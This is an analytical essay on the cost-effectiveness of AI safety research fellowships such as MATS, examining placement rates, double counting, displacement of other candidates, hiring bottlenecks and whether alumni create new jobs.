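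Some of those 17 will find jobs later, and both of their fellowships may then report the same placement. Suppose fellowships fill 100 seats for $4 million and together report 80 placements. The average cost per placement appears to be $50,000. If 11 of those placements are people whom another fellowship has also reported, only 69 different people found work, and the true average is $58,000 per person. The figure of 11 uses Clay's 11.1% as a rough guide to how often double counting could occur. The real number could be lower because not everyone who does a second fellowship gets a job. It could also be higher, because recent alumni have had little time to start a second fellowship and, according to Clay, people are less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn.

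Repeat participation also affects MATS's own figures. A commenter on Clay's post reported that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. If so, 100 seats add only 90 new alumni. At $40,800 a seat and an 80% placement rate, those 90 alumni yield 72 placements at about $57,000 each, compared with $51,000 if every seat went to someone new.

A second fellowship can be worthwhile. The same commenter compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate, and some people may need six months of supervised research to become employable. Another commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would be better served by a grant. For them, a grant equal to MATS's $15,000 summer stipend would cost just over a third as much as another seat and would free the mentor to take someone new.

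### Have placement rates fallen as programs grew?

MATS's three main published results can't be compared directly because they cover different rounds, use different definitions and give alumni different amounts of time to find work. The people in the 2024 survey had left MATS between several months and about two years earlier. The extension participants had been out for just over four months. The alumni behind the 80% figure had been out for more than a year, and some for about four. People who have been out longer have had more time to find a job, but also more time to leave the field.

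MATS could answer the question by reporting, for each round, how many people were in paid AI safety work one year after the main program ended. It would need to define that work the same way for every round and list the people it couldn't trace as a separate category.

Even with complete records, a moderate fall in a program's placement rate would be hard to detect from only two rounds. Suppose a program places 48 of 60 people in one round and 84 of 120 in a later one, so its placement rate drops from 80% to 70%. If the underlying chance of finding work hadn't changed, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 15% of the time. The drop would matter to a funder, though, because the 60 extra seats produced only 36 more placements. At $40,800 a seat, each additional placement cost $68,000, a third more than in the first round. Pooling several rounds of each size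 would give a clearer answer, but by then the funder may already have paid for the expansion.

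## Why do organisations turn away trained junior researchers?

A fellowship's placement rate depends partly on how many employers will take someone with little experience, and between 2023 and 2025 many people complained that few would. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023) reports an outsider's count of 110 AI safety and policy roles on 80,000 Hours' job board in May 2023. Of these, 72 were in research or software engineering, including six that only invited expressions of interest. Only 28 were entry-level research or software jobs in the United States, where more than 65,000 people graduate in computer science each year.

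Most of those graduates have no training in AI safety, so the comparison is little evidence of how trained candidates fare. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, written around the same time by someone who had run several hiring rounds at Apollo Research, is better evidence. It reports "way more good applicants than positions". Employers in other industries expect to spend the first few months training a new hire, but AI safety organisations could choose people who would be useful almost immediately.

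Ávila's pseudonymous *On failing to get EA jobs* gives an applicant's view. (EA is effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety.) Ávila had 18 rejections, then about nine more and three acceptances by June 2024. But only two of the 14 applications listed are clearly for jobs. Most of the others are for fellowships, internships and grants, so the account mainly shows how hard it is to get training.

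Advisers at 80,000 Hours accepted much of this complaint when they heard it from someone who had applied to at least five fellowships with between six and 31 applicants per place. One adviser agreed that the shortage of mentors makes it less valuable for another person to try to enter technical AI safety, but said it is still often worth trying for someone well suited to it. The advisers said the shortage matters much less for people who come through a doctorate or a software engineering job, or who work on governance. They added that machine learning skills are useful elsewhere if the plan fails. This is reasonable advice for an applicant, but if the applicant falls back on another career, the funder has paid to train someone who does not work in AI safety.

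Individual hiring rounds can attract hundreds of applicants. A staff member at 80,000 Hours remembered about 500 applications for an adviser's job, and one job at Open Philanthropy drew more than 1,200. A commenter insisted that over 800 of those 1,200 were careless or automated and had no chance, which would still leave around 400. Neither job was in research, and an Open Philanthropy employee expected its technical AI safety roles to get far fewer applicants than similar research jobs at AI companies, which are better known and pay more.

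An organisation may receive many applications but few from people who can do the work. A former employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, said they would happily have hired any 19-year-old who sent in a good solution to one of its public challenges, but could not recall anyone even saying they had tried. But ERA was so impressed by the 631 applications for its 2023 fellowship that it accepted 31 people, more than it had planned.

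### Why an employer with money may still not hire

MATS conducted 23 interviews in late 2025 and found a shortage of supervisors. This shortage leads technical organisations to look for people who need very little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own questions and produce useful work from the start.

Suppose a senior researcher has four hours a week to supervise new colleagues, and that a recent fellowship graduate needs all four while a more independent researcher needs one. The employer can then hire one graduate or four independent researchers. A graduate's offer to work for half the salary wouldn't help, because the employer is short of supervision, not money. If no independent researcher has applied yet, the employer may even leave the post empty, since hiring the graduate would use up time it wants to keep for a better candidate who might apply next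 month.

A bad hire also uses up those four hours, so employers want strong evidence before they make an offer. The interviewees put most weight on having worked with the candidate themselves or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, and less on interviews, credentials or publications. Academic references helped little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowship alumni therefore have an advantage, since a mentor has watched them work for months and other employers may know the mentor.

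A good reference can produce a net placement if the employer would otherwise have left the post empty for fear of hiring the wrong person. Programs could get more of these placements by giving employers better information about participants. Some interviewees wanted a standard evaluation from each mentor, covering qualities such as independence and speed.

Others wanted to observe participants for longer because they thought three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. A few instead suggested a four-week trial used only for hiring, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Neither proposal would give senior researchers more time to supervise people after they are hired.

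Some experienced professionals who have tried to enter the field blame employers for being too cautious. One went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Interviewees also described employers who openly preferred an empty post to the risk of a wrong hire. A commenter with a background in financial services replied that firms in his industry accept the occasional bad hire as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts unfilled.

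If employers turn junior researchers away mainly out of caution, they could fill more posts without adding supervisors by taking more risks. If the main problem is a shortage of supervision, the extra hires would get too little guidance. The complaints about caution came mostly from people with long careers in other fields, many of whom were not applying for research jobs, so they are weaker evidence about junior researchers. The two explanations also overlap, because a hiring mistake does more harm when supervisors have little time to correct it.

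### How far to trust the interviews

Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* describes an earlier study, for which MATS conducted 31 interviews of between 30 minutes and two hours in the winter and spring of 2024. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd later described the interviewees as leaders or hiring managers at all the major AI safety labs. The report also includes funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts among them, so some of the 31 may not have been recruiting researchers.

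Neither study shows how common each problem is. For the first, in 2024, MATS interviewed people anonymously and published what it took to be their consensus, so readers can't tell which employers said what. For the second, MATS chose organisations based on its own knowledge of the field and interviewed fewer people from governance than from technical work.

MATS also has an interest in the findings, because it trains junior researchers. Its 2025 report concludes that fellowships play a "crucial role" in hiring and includes an appeal for donations towards the next round, so that conclusion deserves some suspicion. The finding that employers lack the capacity to take on junior researchers is more credible, because it weakens the case for funding MATS to train more of them.

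80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), a newsletter about what AI safety organisations want in a hire, seems more encouraging. It concludes from the responses that people don't need ten years of experience or an unusual skill set, and that initiative and a willingness to learn are often enough. The two views can be reconciled, because both sets of employers would be satisfied with someone who has two years of experience and can run a project alone, and might both be dissatisfied with someone who has a doctorate but needs weekly direction.

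### How many junior vacancies are there?

The estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 appeared that spring without a calculation or a list of the programs it covers. It seems to cover mainly technical programs, because the same source gives a separate guess in the mid-hundreds for policy and governance programs.

The meaning of the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people depends heavily on whether it includes SPAR. Two SPAR rounds of 500 people each would account for 1,000 of the total, or 40% to 50%, while three MATS rounds of 120 people each would add only 360. The estimate is plausible if it includes SPAR, but it is then a much weaker guide to how many people are ready for a research job, because many of SPAR's beginners may not be looking for a full-time job yet.

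No count of junior vacancies covers the whole field. 80,000 Hours listed an average of 105 AI-related roles a month in 2024, up from 63 in 2023. Most were for people with one to nine years of experience, and fewer were for beginners or very senior staff. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise those jobs.

AIS Hiring Snapshot found a stronger bias towards experience among the 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The four may include some training places, because the count treats "intern" and "fellow" in a title as signs of an entry-level role. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so some of those jobs could have gone to junior candidates.

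Counting the vacancies open on a single day makes junior jobs look rarer than they are if they fill faster than senior ones. Suppose an employer advertises one junior and one senior job every month, and takes one month to fill each junior job and three to fill each senior one. On a typical day it has one junior and three senior vacancies, so a quarter of its vacancies are junior, even though half the jobs it advertises are.

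The next table combines these uncertainties by taking the roughly 520 research postings a year on 80,000 Hours' board and varying the share open to recent fellowship graduates. The 6% figure comes from the June snapshot, which covers all kinds of jobs. The higher shares are assumptions.

| Research postings open to a recent graduate | Postings a year | Graduates per posting, using the full estimate | Graduates per posting, leaving out 1,000 SPAR participants |
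|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 31 | 64 to 80 | 32 to 48 |
| 25% | 131 | 15 to 19 | 8 to 11 |
| 50% | 262 | 8 to 10 | 4 to 6 |

Even in the most favourable case, there are at least four graduates for each research job on the 80,000 Hours job board, though many jobs never appear there. 80,000 Hours could narrow the range considerably just by publishing the number of research roles at each level of experience, because it already records the skills and experience level for each listing.

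### How a shortage and a surplus can exist together

A field can have too many junior researchers and too few senior ones, so that employers struggle to find suitable people while juniors struggle to find jobs. Suppose it has 20 vacancies, 15 of which need an experienced person, and 40 trained juniors and five experienced researchers apply. Employers hire all five experienced applicants and five of the juniors. Ten posts stay empty, and 35 juniors have no job. Training another 20 juniors would leave the same ten posts empty and raise the number of juniors without a job to 55.

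MATS's 2024 interviews fit this pattern. Safety teams at the large AI companies and organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted "amplifiers", who manage projects and help other researchers do more. According to a summary posted with *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, the companies wanted experienced iterators and the small organisations wanted people with at least some experience. A few months at a fellowship can teach somebody to run experiments but rarely makes them experienced. The interviewees in 2025 still wanted iterators, though they expected AI to take over much of the routine work within a few years.

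Many vacancies are also for work other than research. In the three years of job postings analysed by Weronika (2026), 80,000 Hours had not tagged 57% as research. Among 645 postings at large AI companies, 48.7% called for information security skills and only 37.1% for research. Research was a main skill in just 8.6% of 349 leadership postings, which makes these jobs even further from what fellowships teach, although Weronika warns that many may still require some technical knowledge.

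Training programs have nevertheless concentrated on research. One count from 2025 found more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships. Only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and none of the three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Very few programs prepare people for AI security. Funding another research fellowship therefore adds candidates to the most crowded part of the job market.

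Candidates for policy jobs often lack practical knowledge of government. Interviewees told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which government agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learned this by working in government, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices or agencies. Some jobs also require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, which training can't provide.

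Operations is harder to judge, because employers reportedly receive hundreds of applications for general posts and find almost nobody suitable. They can hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field, but for jobs such as managing a program, they usually want someone who already understands AI safety and has run something similar. An unfilled operations job can also hold up research hiring, because a head of operations may make it possible to recruit and manage several more researchers.

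Retraining surplus researchers might fill some of these gaps. Kidd calls amplifiers the "low-hanging fruit" of building the field. An experienced hiring manager says he can teach a technical person to manage others, but can't teach a professional manager enough technical understanding to set priorities well. If he is right, research training is a useful start for research managers and some team leaders, though somebody still has to give them management experience. It is much less useful for a security engineer.

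### Rules, grantmakers and internal transfers

Some organisations have supervisors, money and suitable candidates but can't create or fill a post quickly. Headcount rules at some larger employers can cause delays, and so can government recruitment procedures. The UK civil service normally requires open competition for jobs, which the AI Security Institute found too slow for hiring the specialists it needed.

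*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes a new kind of exception that the Commission tested for the Institute. The Commission approved certain types of role in advance, so that the Institute could recruit a small number of people for a fixed period within agreed limits. The Institute kept several rounds of technical and behavioural interviews. Its recruitment rules matter to the wider field because it is a large employer, with 215 of the 386 public-sector postings in Weronika's data. Faster procedures help most with hiring specialists who are ready to work, and do little for junior candidates who still need a supervisor.

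A shortage of grantmakers' time limits the number of jobs at nonprofits and independent research posts. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $300 million, each is responsible for an average of $5 million to $10 million. He says promising opportunities go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. A new organisation that would have hired three junior researchers might therefore never start, even though a funder would have been willing to pay for it.

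Grantmaking capacity is growing. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four to ten grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled over the same period. Both may have trouble growing faster without choosing worse grants. They also compete with research organisations for some of the same experienced people. When a senior researcher becomes a grantmaker, more money can go to new posts, but the field has one fewer supervisor.

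AI companies can also expand their safety work without hiring anyone. Teichman distinguishes safety research, which tests new ideas, from implementation, which builds those ideas into products. Implementation requires a senior software engineer who can reduce harmful output without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly give these jobs to engineers they already employ, who know the systems. In August 2026, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, more people than there are in a round of MATS. Fellowship alumni have a better chance of getting research roles at these companies, especially if they specialise in something the company needs, such as testing language models. When a company announces that it is putting many more people on safety, this is therefore poor evidence that it will hire more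 fellowship alumni.

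## How many placements would have happened anyway?

Net placements are those that remain after a funder subtracts participants who would have entered the field anyway, and then those who displaced another candidate.

Suppose a program trains 100 people at Kidd's $40,800 each and 80 of them find AI safety work. If 40% of the 80 would have entered the field anyway, the program brought in 48 people. If half of those 48 displaced another candidate, the field gained 24 people, at a cost of $170,000 per person gained instead of $51,000 per placement. The displacement rate applies only to the 48, because the other 32 would have competed for posts anyway. Subtracting both percentages from the original 80 would undercount the gain as eight people.

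Surveying alumni can help estimate how many would have entered the field anyway, but it can't measure displacement, because alumni rarely know who the employer's second choice was or whether the job would have stayed empty without them.

### What participants say they would have done

At the start of the Winter 2023-24 round, MATS asked participants what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answer, from 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, 13% would have done independent alignment research with a mentor, and 13% would have taken classes. Seven of the eight people who would have had a mentor were students.

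MATS told participants to choose the single best category, but its summary says they could give several answers. If each person gave only one, 37% expected to do alignment research that winter anyway. If all of them would have entered the field without MATS, the cost per placement rises from $51,000 to about $81,000, before any correction for displacement. Counting only the eight who would have had a mentor gives about $59,000. If, in addition to the full 37%, half of those who would have been at a technology company or taking classes would have entered the field later, the cost is about $111,000.

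That range is wide because the question covered only one winter, while a funder also cares about later years. Someone doing unpaid research alone might have run out of savings by spring and gone back to software, and someone with a job at a technology company might have applied to MATS again the next year. Participants may also have been too optimistic about their alternatives. One expected to become a research engineer at an AI company but admitted this might not have been realistic.

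To answer the question, participants also had to imagine that MATS didn't exist. A funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places needs to know what those 20 people would do if MATS went ahead without them. They could apply to the next round, so more of them might enter the field anyway than the survey suggests.

Another participant would have joined the Astra fellowship if they hadn't gone to MATS. Their choice left a place at Astra for someone else, who may have needed it more. The field can therefore gain a trained person even when the participant would have entered the field anyway, as long as the other program fills the place.

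MATS asked alumni in its 2024 survey whether the program had helped them in hiring rounds, and only 8% said it hadn't. But alumni who were helped could still have found a similar job a few months later without the program. Similarly, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but someone could answer "possibly" while thinking the publication would likely have happened anyway.

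Some individual answers were more definite. One alumnus probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, though they were less than 70% confident that the change was for the better. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had begun to doubt that their counterfactual impact would be good. Alumni can't check whether an employer has other good candidates, even if they suspect it does.

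### A French experiment on displacement

The best evidence on displacement comes from the French trial of help for young job seekers. Most trials of this kind choose people at random within one labour market and compare those who get help with those who don't. Crépon and colleagues also varied the share of eligible job seekers offered help in each market. They sorted the areas served by 235 public employment offices into 47 groups of five similar areas, and randomly assigned the five areas in each group to offer help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. They then chose at random who would receive the offer within each area.

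People were eligible if they were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had been out of work or underemployed for at least six months. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated caseworker, who was supposed to meet them every week. The government paid an agency a quarter of its fee when someone enrolled, 40% when that person found a job lasting more than six months, and the rest if they were still employed six months later.

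According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than similar people in areas with no program. An offer of help therefore made almost no difference compared with living in an area with no program.

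Only 35% of the people offered help enrolled. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 who did, 36 found long-term jobs because of the program, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 eligible people in the same areas who did not receive help missed out on jobs because of it. Taken literally, these estimates mean that more people missed out on jobs because of the program than found them, but the researchers warn against this reading because the estimates are also consistent with no net effect.

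The advantage had also disappeared by 12 months. The program mainly helped some people find work slightly sooner while others took longer. A fellowship that counted placements after eight months could mistake a faster start for an additional researcher.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than it looks in summary. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it appears among men but not women, which surprised the researchers. They also couldn't show that the loss grew as more people in an area received help. That may be because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of graduates offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than ten percentage points. An earlier note by J-PAL (2011), apparently on the same experiment, reported that people who weren't helped were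 no worse off than those in areas where no one was offered help.

### Would the same happen in AI safety?

Displacement in France was much larger in some places than others. In high-unemployment areas, jobseekers without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work after the 2008 recession began. Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement in other conditions. Displacement also tended to be stronger in occupations where eligible graduates competed mainly with each other, although this held for fixed-term contracts and not for long-term jobs in general.

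Both patterns weaken the case for a large expansion of fellowships. Junior AI safety researchers face many competitors for each post, a good share of whom have probably done a fellowship too. The model used to explain displacement also fits. In it, employers can't create enough jobs for all the extra applicants when another input, such as management, is fixed in the short run. In AI safety, senior researchers' time to supervise may be fixed in the same way.

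But the French program helped people search for jobs and did little to make them better at the work, whereas a fellowship gives participants months of research experience. If an employer has left a post empty because nobody was good enough, a participant who becomes good enough can fill it without displacing anyone. Eight months also gave French employers little time to create new jobs, and a funder of AI safety training may be willing to wait several years for them.

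The French results therefore give good reason to expect some displacement in AI safety, especially among juniors, but we can't use them to choose a rate. Repeating the experiment in AI safety would be difficult. It worked in France because local labour markets there are fairly separate, and only 17% of the eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. AI safety employers recruit internationally, so training more people in London also affects candidates in Berkeley.

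### When a better hire is worth paying for

Even if every trainee took a job that someone else would have filled, training could still improve the field by putting better researchers in those jobs. MATS believes most of its expected impact comes from finding and developing the most promising applicants. If so, replacing an ordinary researcher with an excellent one may be worth more than adding another ordinary one.

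A placement could be worth its cost even if the participant's work is only slightly better than that of the person they displaced. As a rough calculation, suppose a junior researcher's work is worth $150,000 a year to the field and they stay for three years, for a total of $450,000. A $51,000 placement then breaks even if the participant's work is worth about $51,000, or 11%, more than the displaced person's would have been. If a year of work is worth less than $150,000, the percentage difference would have to be larger.

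The employer's second choice may find another AI safety job, so the relevant comparison may be between the person hired and whoever ends up outside the field. That person is probably weaker than the second choice, which strengthens the argument for paying for better hires.

The program gets credit only for improvements it caused. If an excellent applicant would have found the same job anyway, the program contributed only what the applicant learned from it. Participants in Winter 2023-24 rated their own improvement at about 1.5 points out of ten in technical depth and 1.4 in research taste, or judgement about which questions to pursue, but some of them would have learned a good deal that winter anyway.

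A fellowship can also help someone get hired without making them a better researcher. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them in hiring rounds, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them career capital that employers could easily recognise. Better skills benefit the field even if the alumnus takes a job someone else would have got. A recognisable name on a CV may only move the alumnus ahead of an equally good candidate who didn't do the fellowship. The name is more valuable if it leads a cautious employer to fill a post that would have stayed empty, or helps the employer pick the better of two candidates.

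An employer could test the argument by comparing fellowship alumni with its other junior hires after a year, using reviewers who don't know who was a fellow. If the alumni did no better, the case for funding the program would have to depend on the number of people it adds.

### Following the people a program turned away

The cheapest way to improve on alumni surveys is to follow the applicants who nearly got in. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list for Summer 2026. Two years later, it could compare the share of participants in paid AI safety work with the share among waitlisted applicants it never admitted. If those shares were 80% and 50%, the program would have added about 30 people to the field for every 100 places, at roughly $136,000 per person added.

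Comparing MATS participants with waitlisted applicants would estimate how many participants would have entered the field anyway, based on what people did rather than what they predicted. The comparison would probably overstate the program's effect, because mentors preferred the applicants they admitted. Some waitlisted applicants would also have trained elsewhere. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because participants could have done the same if MATS had turned them away. But funders should remember that someone else paid for that training.

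Comparing participants with waitlisted applicants can't detect displacement, and displacement can inflate the measured effect. Suppose 100 participants and 100 waitlisted applicants compete for the same 100 jobs. Without the program, each group would get 50. With it, participants get 80 and waitlisted applicants get 20. The study would find a gap of 60 percentage points, although the number of people working in the field would be the same.

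Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off reduces the problem of unequal ability. An applicant who narrowly gets in is probably similar to one who narrowly misses, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off is likely to be due to the program. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, applied this method to postdoctoral awards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using all applications from 1980 to 2000. They found that an award led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

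*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) studied the same awards with an outcome closer to a placement. Among people who applied between 1996 and 2008, an award raised the chance of later winning an NIH research grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. So for every 100 awards, only about six to eight people won a later grant because of the award. An award cost NIH about $49,000 on average in 2008, which implies roughly $600,000 to $780,000 for each additional scientist with a later grant. That figure covers research as well as training, but it would be far lower if every former fellow who later won a grant were counted as a result of the program.

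The effect is small partly because unsuccessful applicants had good alternatives. According to Heggeness and colleagues, many could work on a mentor's grant, join another training program or apply again. A strong applicant rejected by one AI safety fellowship may have similar options.

Tracking only the grant winners can mislead even when applicants have no good alternatives, because talented young researchers tend to become more productive with age. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared Russian grant winners in medicine with rejected applicants and found no greater increase in publications or citations among the winners.

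MATS has no single cut-off to study. In Winter 2023-24 it had 429 applicants, and individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. Some NIH institutes also lacked a strict cut-off, because they did not fund applications in order of score, so Heggeness and colleagues matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. MATS could instead compare the last person each mentor accepted with the next person on that mentor's list. Winter 2023-24 would be a good round to start with, because MATS lacked the money to accept some people whom mentors wanted and whom it considered generally quite talented.

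This comparison is useful to a funder considering expansion because it measures the program's effect on applicants near the cut-off, the people an expansion would admit. But it would show only whether those people would have entered the field without the program. In the NIH studies, a former fellow who wins a research grant may leave less money for other scientists, and comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off does not count that loss.

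### Choosing at random among near-equals

A lottery would show most clearly whether the program causes people to enter the field. A mentor with one place left could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could toss a coin to choose between them. Because chance alone would decide who gets in, any difference between the later careers of those admitted and those turned away, beyond what chance could produce, would come from the program.

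MATS lets mentors choose applicants because it thinks they are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, so mentors might resist random selection. But a mentor who can't tell which of two applicants is better loses little by flipping a coin, especially since predictions of performance seem noisy.

Sample size is a more serious obstacle. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between placement rates of 80% and 60%, a study would need about 80 people in each group. If 60 mentors each supplied one pair each round, two rounds would be enough. Detecting a ten-point difference would require about 290 people in each group, or five rounds. Several programs could pool their results if they defined a placement the same way.

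Applicants who lost the lottery for MATS places would probably apply to other fellowships, and some would get in. That would shrink the measured effect of MATS, but it would also mean that some lottery winners left places at other fellowships free for other people. A study would miss those people if it followed only the lottery applicants.

It would also miss displacement, since winners and losers look for work in the same market. The French experiment suggests how large the error can be. A standard randomised trial within each area would have shown a gain of 57 long-term jobs per 1,000 people who enrolled. Crépon and colleagues estimated the true gain to those people at 36 per 1,000, before subtracting the jobs other people lost. On the standard estimate, €100,000 spent on the program would have helped about ten more people find work within eight months, but once the researchers allowed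 for displacement, they found no improvement.

### How to look for displacement directly

To measure displacement, researchers must compare whole labour markets or find out what would have happened to particular posts. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* takes the first approach, comparing postdoctoral researchers in biomedical and other fields before and after NIH's funding doubled. Biomedical researchers' average time in their latest postdoctoral post rose by about four months, while in other fields it fell by about two. Trainees may have waited longer because permanent jobs did not keep pace, but the extra money may also have paid for longer posts.

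A similar study could compare parts of AI safety, such as interpretability and governance, as fellowships train more people in one and fewer in another. If junior hiring did not rise where training grew fastest, displacement would be a likely explanation. But there are only a few such areas, and people move between them. MATS also says that the number of places it can offer depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. Enthusiastic funders could also pay for more jobs in those mentors' areas, which would make it look as though training had created the jobs.

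Asking employers would be quicker. For each fellowship alumnus hired, a program could ask whether the employer had another acceptable candidate, how much worse that person seemed, and whether the post would otherwise have stayed empty. Employers should answer soon after the decision, before they forget the runner-up or start to favor the person they hired. If 30 of 80 employers had no acceptable alternative, at least 30 of the alumni hired displaced nobody directly.

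For the other 50, the program would need to know what happened to the runner-up. With the candidates' permission, employers could share their contact details, and someone independent could contact them a year later. Some runners-up would have taken jobs that other candidates would otherwise have gotten, and the program would have to follow those candidates too. Even a careful study would therefore have to stop following candidates at some point and report a range.

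## Can the number of jobs grow with the number of people trained?

Displacement matters less if the people a program trains go on to create jobs. Kidd (2023) made this argument in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, in response to worries that MATS's graduates would not find work. MATS could already cite a new team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two new organisations, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. Apollo tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, followed in October 2023.

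### How many jobs have alumni created?

About 10% of MATS's pre-2025 alumni are founders. Kidd counts anyone who founded an AI safety organisation or team. In its advertisement for the Winter 2026 round, MATS counts co-founders of start-ups that are still active. Both count people rather than organisations, so two alumni who start an organisation together count as two founders.

MATS had 446 alumni by late 2025. Subtracting the 98 from Summer 2025 and the 80 MATS expected to admit for Winter 2024-25 leaves about 268, of whom 27 would be founders. If those founders worked in pairs, they would have started about 13 organisations.

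Apollo Research listed 36 staff on its website in July 2026, not counting its board and advisers. Timaeus had about 20 people in spring 2026, up from four at its founding. If the other 11 organisations employ five people each (an invented figure), all 13 provide 111 jobs, or 84 after subtracting the founders' own. That is about 31 jobs for other people per 100 alumni. The result ranges from 19 to 52 jobs per 100 alumni if the assumed staff at each of the 11 ranges from two to ten.

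If 80 of every 100 alumni take AI safety jobs, 31 new jobs replace a good part of the 80 they fill. In the earlier example, heavy competition raised the cost of the next placement to $500,000. The new jobs would lower that to about $130,000, assuming the field starts with one opening per trainee.

That estimate is generous because fellowship graduates can't fill all of these jobs. Much of Apollo's recent hiring is for Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents. Apollo has advertised for an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer and a product security engineer, and doesn't require a formal background in AI safety. It offers no internships, according to Apollo Research's *We're hiring*, although its staff mentor in fellowships.

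### Would these organisations exist without MATS?

Kidd quotes a testimonial in which Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". A respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey said much the same, but that could have been Hobbhahn or a co-founder, so the response may not be independent evidence.

The case for Timaeus is less clear. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, is a MATS alumnus who recommends the program warmly, but that does not mean Timaeus depended on it. Timaeus also needed Daniel Murfet, its head of research, who gave up a tenured academic post to apply his field of mathematics to alignment.

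In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute had started a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. MATS now lists Resolution among the organisations its researchers founded. But Resolution names a founding team of four people from Timaeus, including Murfet, and three from the Institute, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. All seven already worked on AI safety, so their new jobs added nobody to the field. Resolution has a $160 million grant and can now hire others, but it would be wrong to credit MATS with every job that results.

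Even if an organisation exists because of MATS, some of its jobs might have appeared elsewhere. Without Apollo, its funders might have paid for similar posts at another nonprofit. If half of the 84 jobs would have existed anyway, every 100 alumni add about 16 jobs, and the cost of the next placement in the example rises to about $210,000.

Future rounds may also produce fewer founders per 100 people. MATS calls people who create new research agendas "connectors", and one of its staff says that most organisations start with a single connector. Kidd thinks the share of strong connectors in each round has fallen, although their number has generally risen as rounds have grown. A funder paying for 20 more places therefore can't assume that two of the new participants will become founders, and has even less reason to expect one of them to build an organisation like Apollo.

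### Does the field undervalue founders?

Kidd wants many more founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he says that applications from mentors are growing by 50% a year and applications from participants even faster, while the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. He doesn't explain how he measured the 25%. At that rate, the field would be six times its present size in eight years. Kidd talks about making it 10 to 100 times larger in that time, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year.

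Kidd argues that founding an organisation is unattractive because researchers get more status, often more pay, and easier access to offices and advisers than founders do. People who worry most about AI risk tend to be cautious and theoretical, which makes them less likely to start companies. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, so an ambitious founder can't count on their support. Kidd wants funders to ask explicitly for new organisations and give examples of ones they would like to see. He admits that these are "hot takes" and that he has a conflict of interest as a founder himself.

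The post drew a lot of disagreement. One commenter said people who just want the field to grow should join a large organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb many people. Existing nonprofits can grow quickly too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces a plan to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, while Timaeus took about two and a half years to add 16 people. An established organisation already has managers and a reputation with funders, and it can create a job without waiting for someone to have a good idea.

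Another objection, from a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, is that founding an organisation is very hard for juniors, because founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing, have no mentor to defer to and often get no clear sign of a mistake. The commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder, though someone asked whether Apollo had one when it started. If the commenter is right, founders come from the same small group as mentors and supervisors, and each new organisation takes one of them away from existing teams.

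Others doubted that more people would mean more useful work. A former recruiter described workshops held between 2018 and 2020 to interest people in AI safety. The recruiter's clearest effect on any participant was that one left a job outside machine learning to help make AI more capable at OpenAI. Another commenter saw little value in a fifth company that tests AI models, and thought people should start something only when nobody else is working on the problem.

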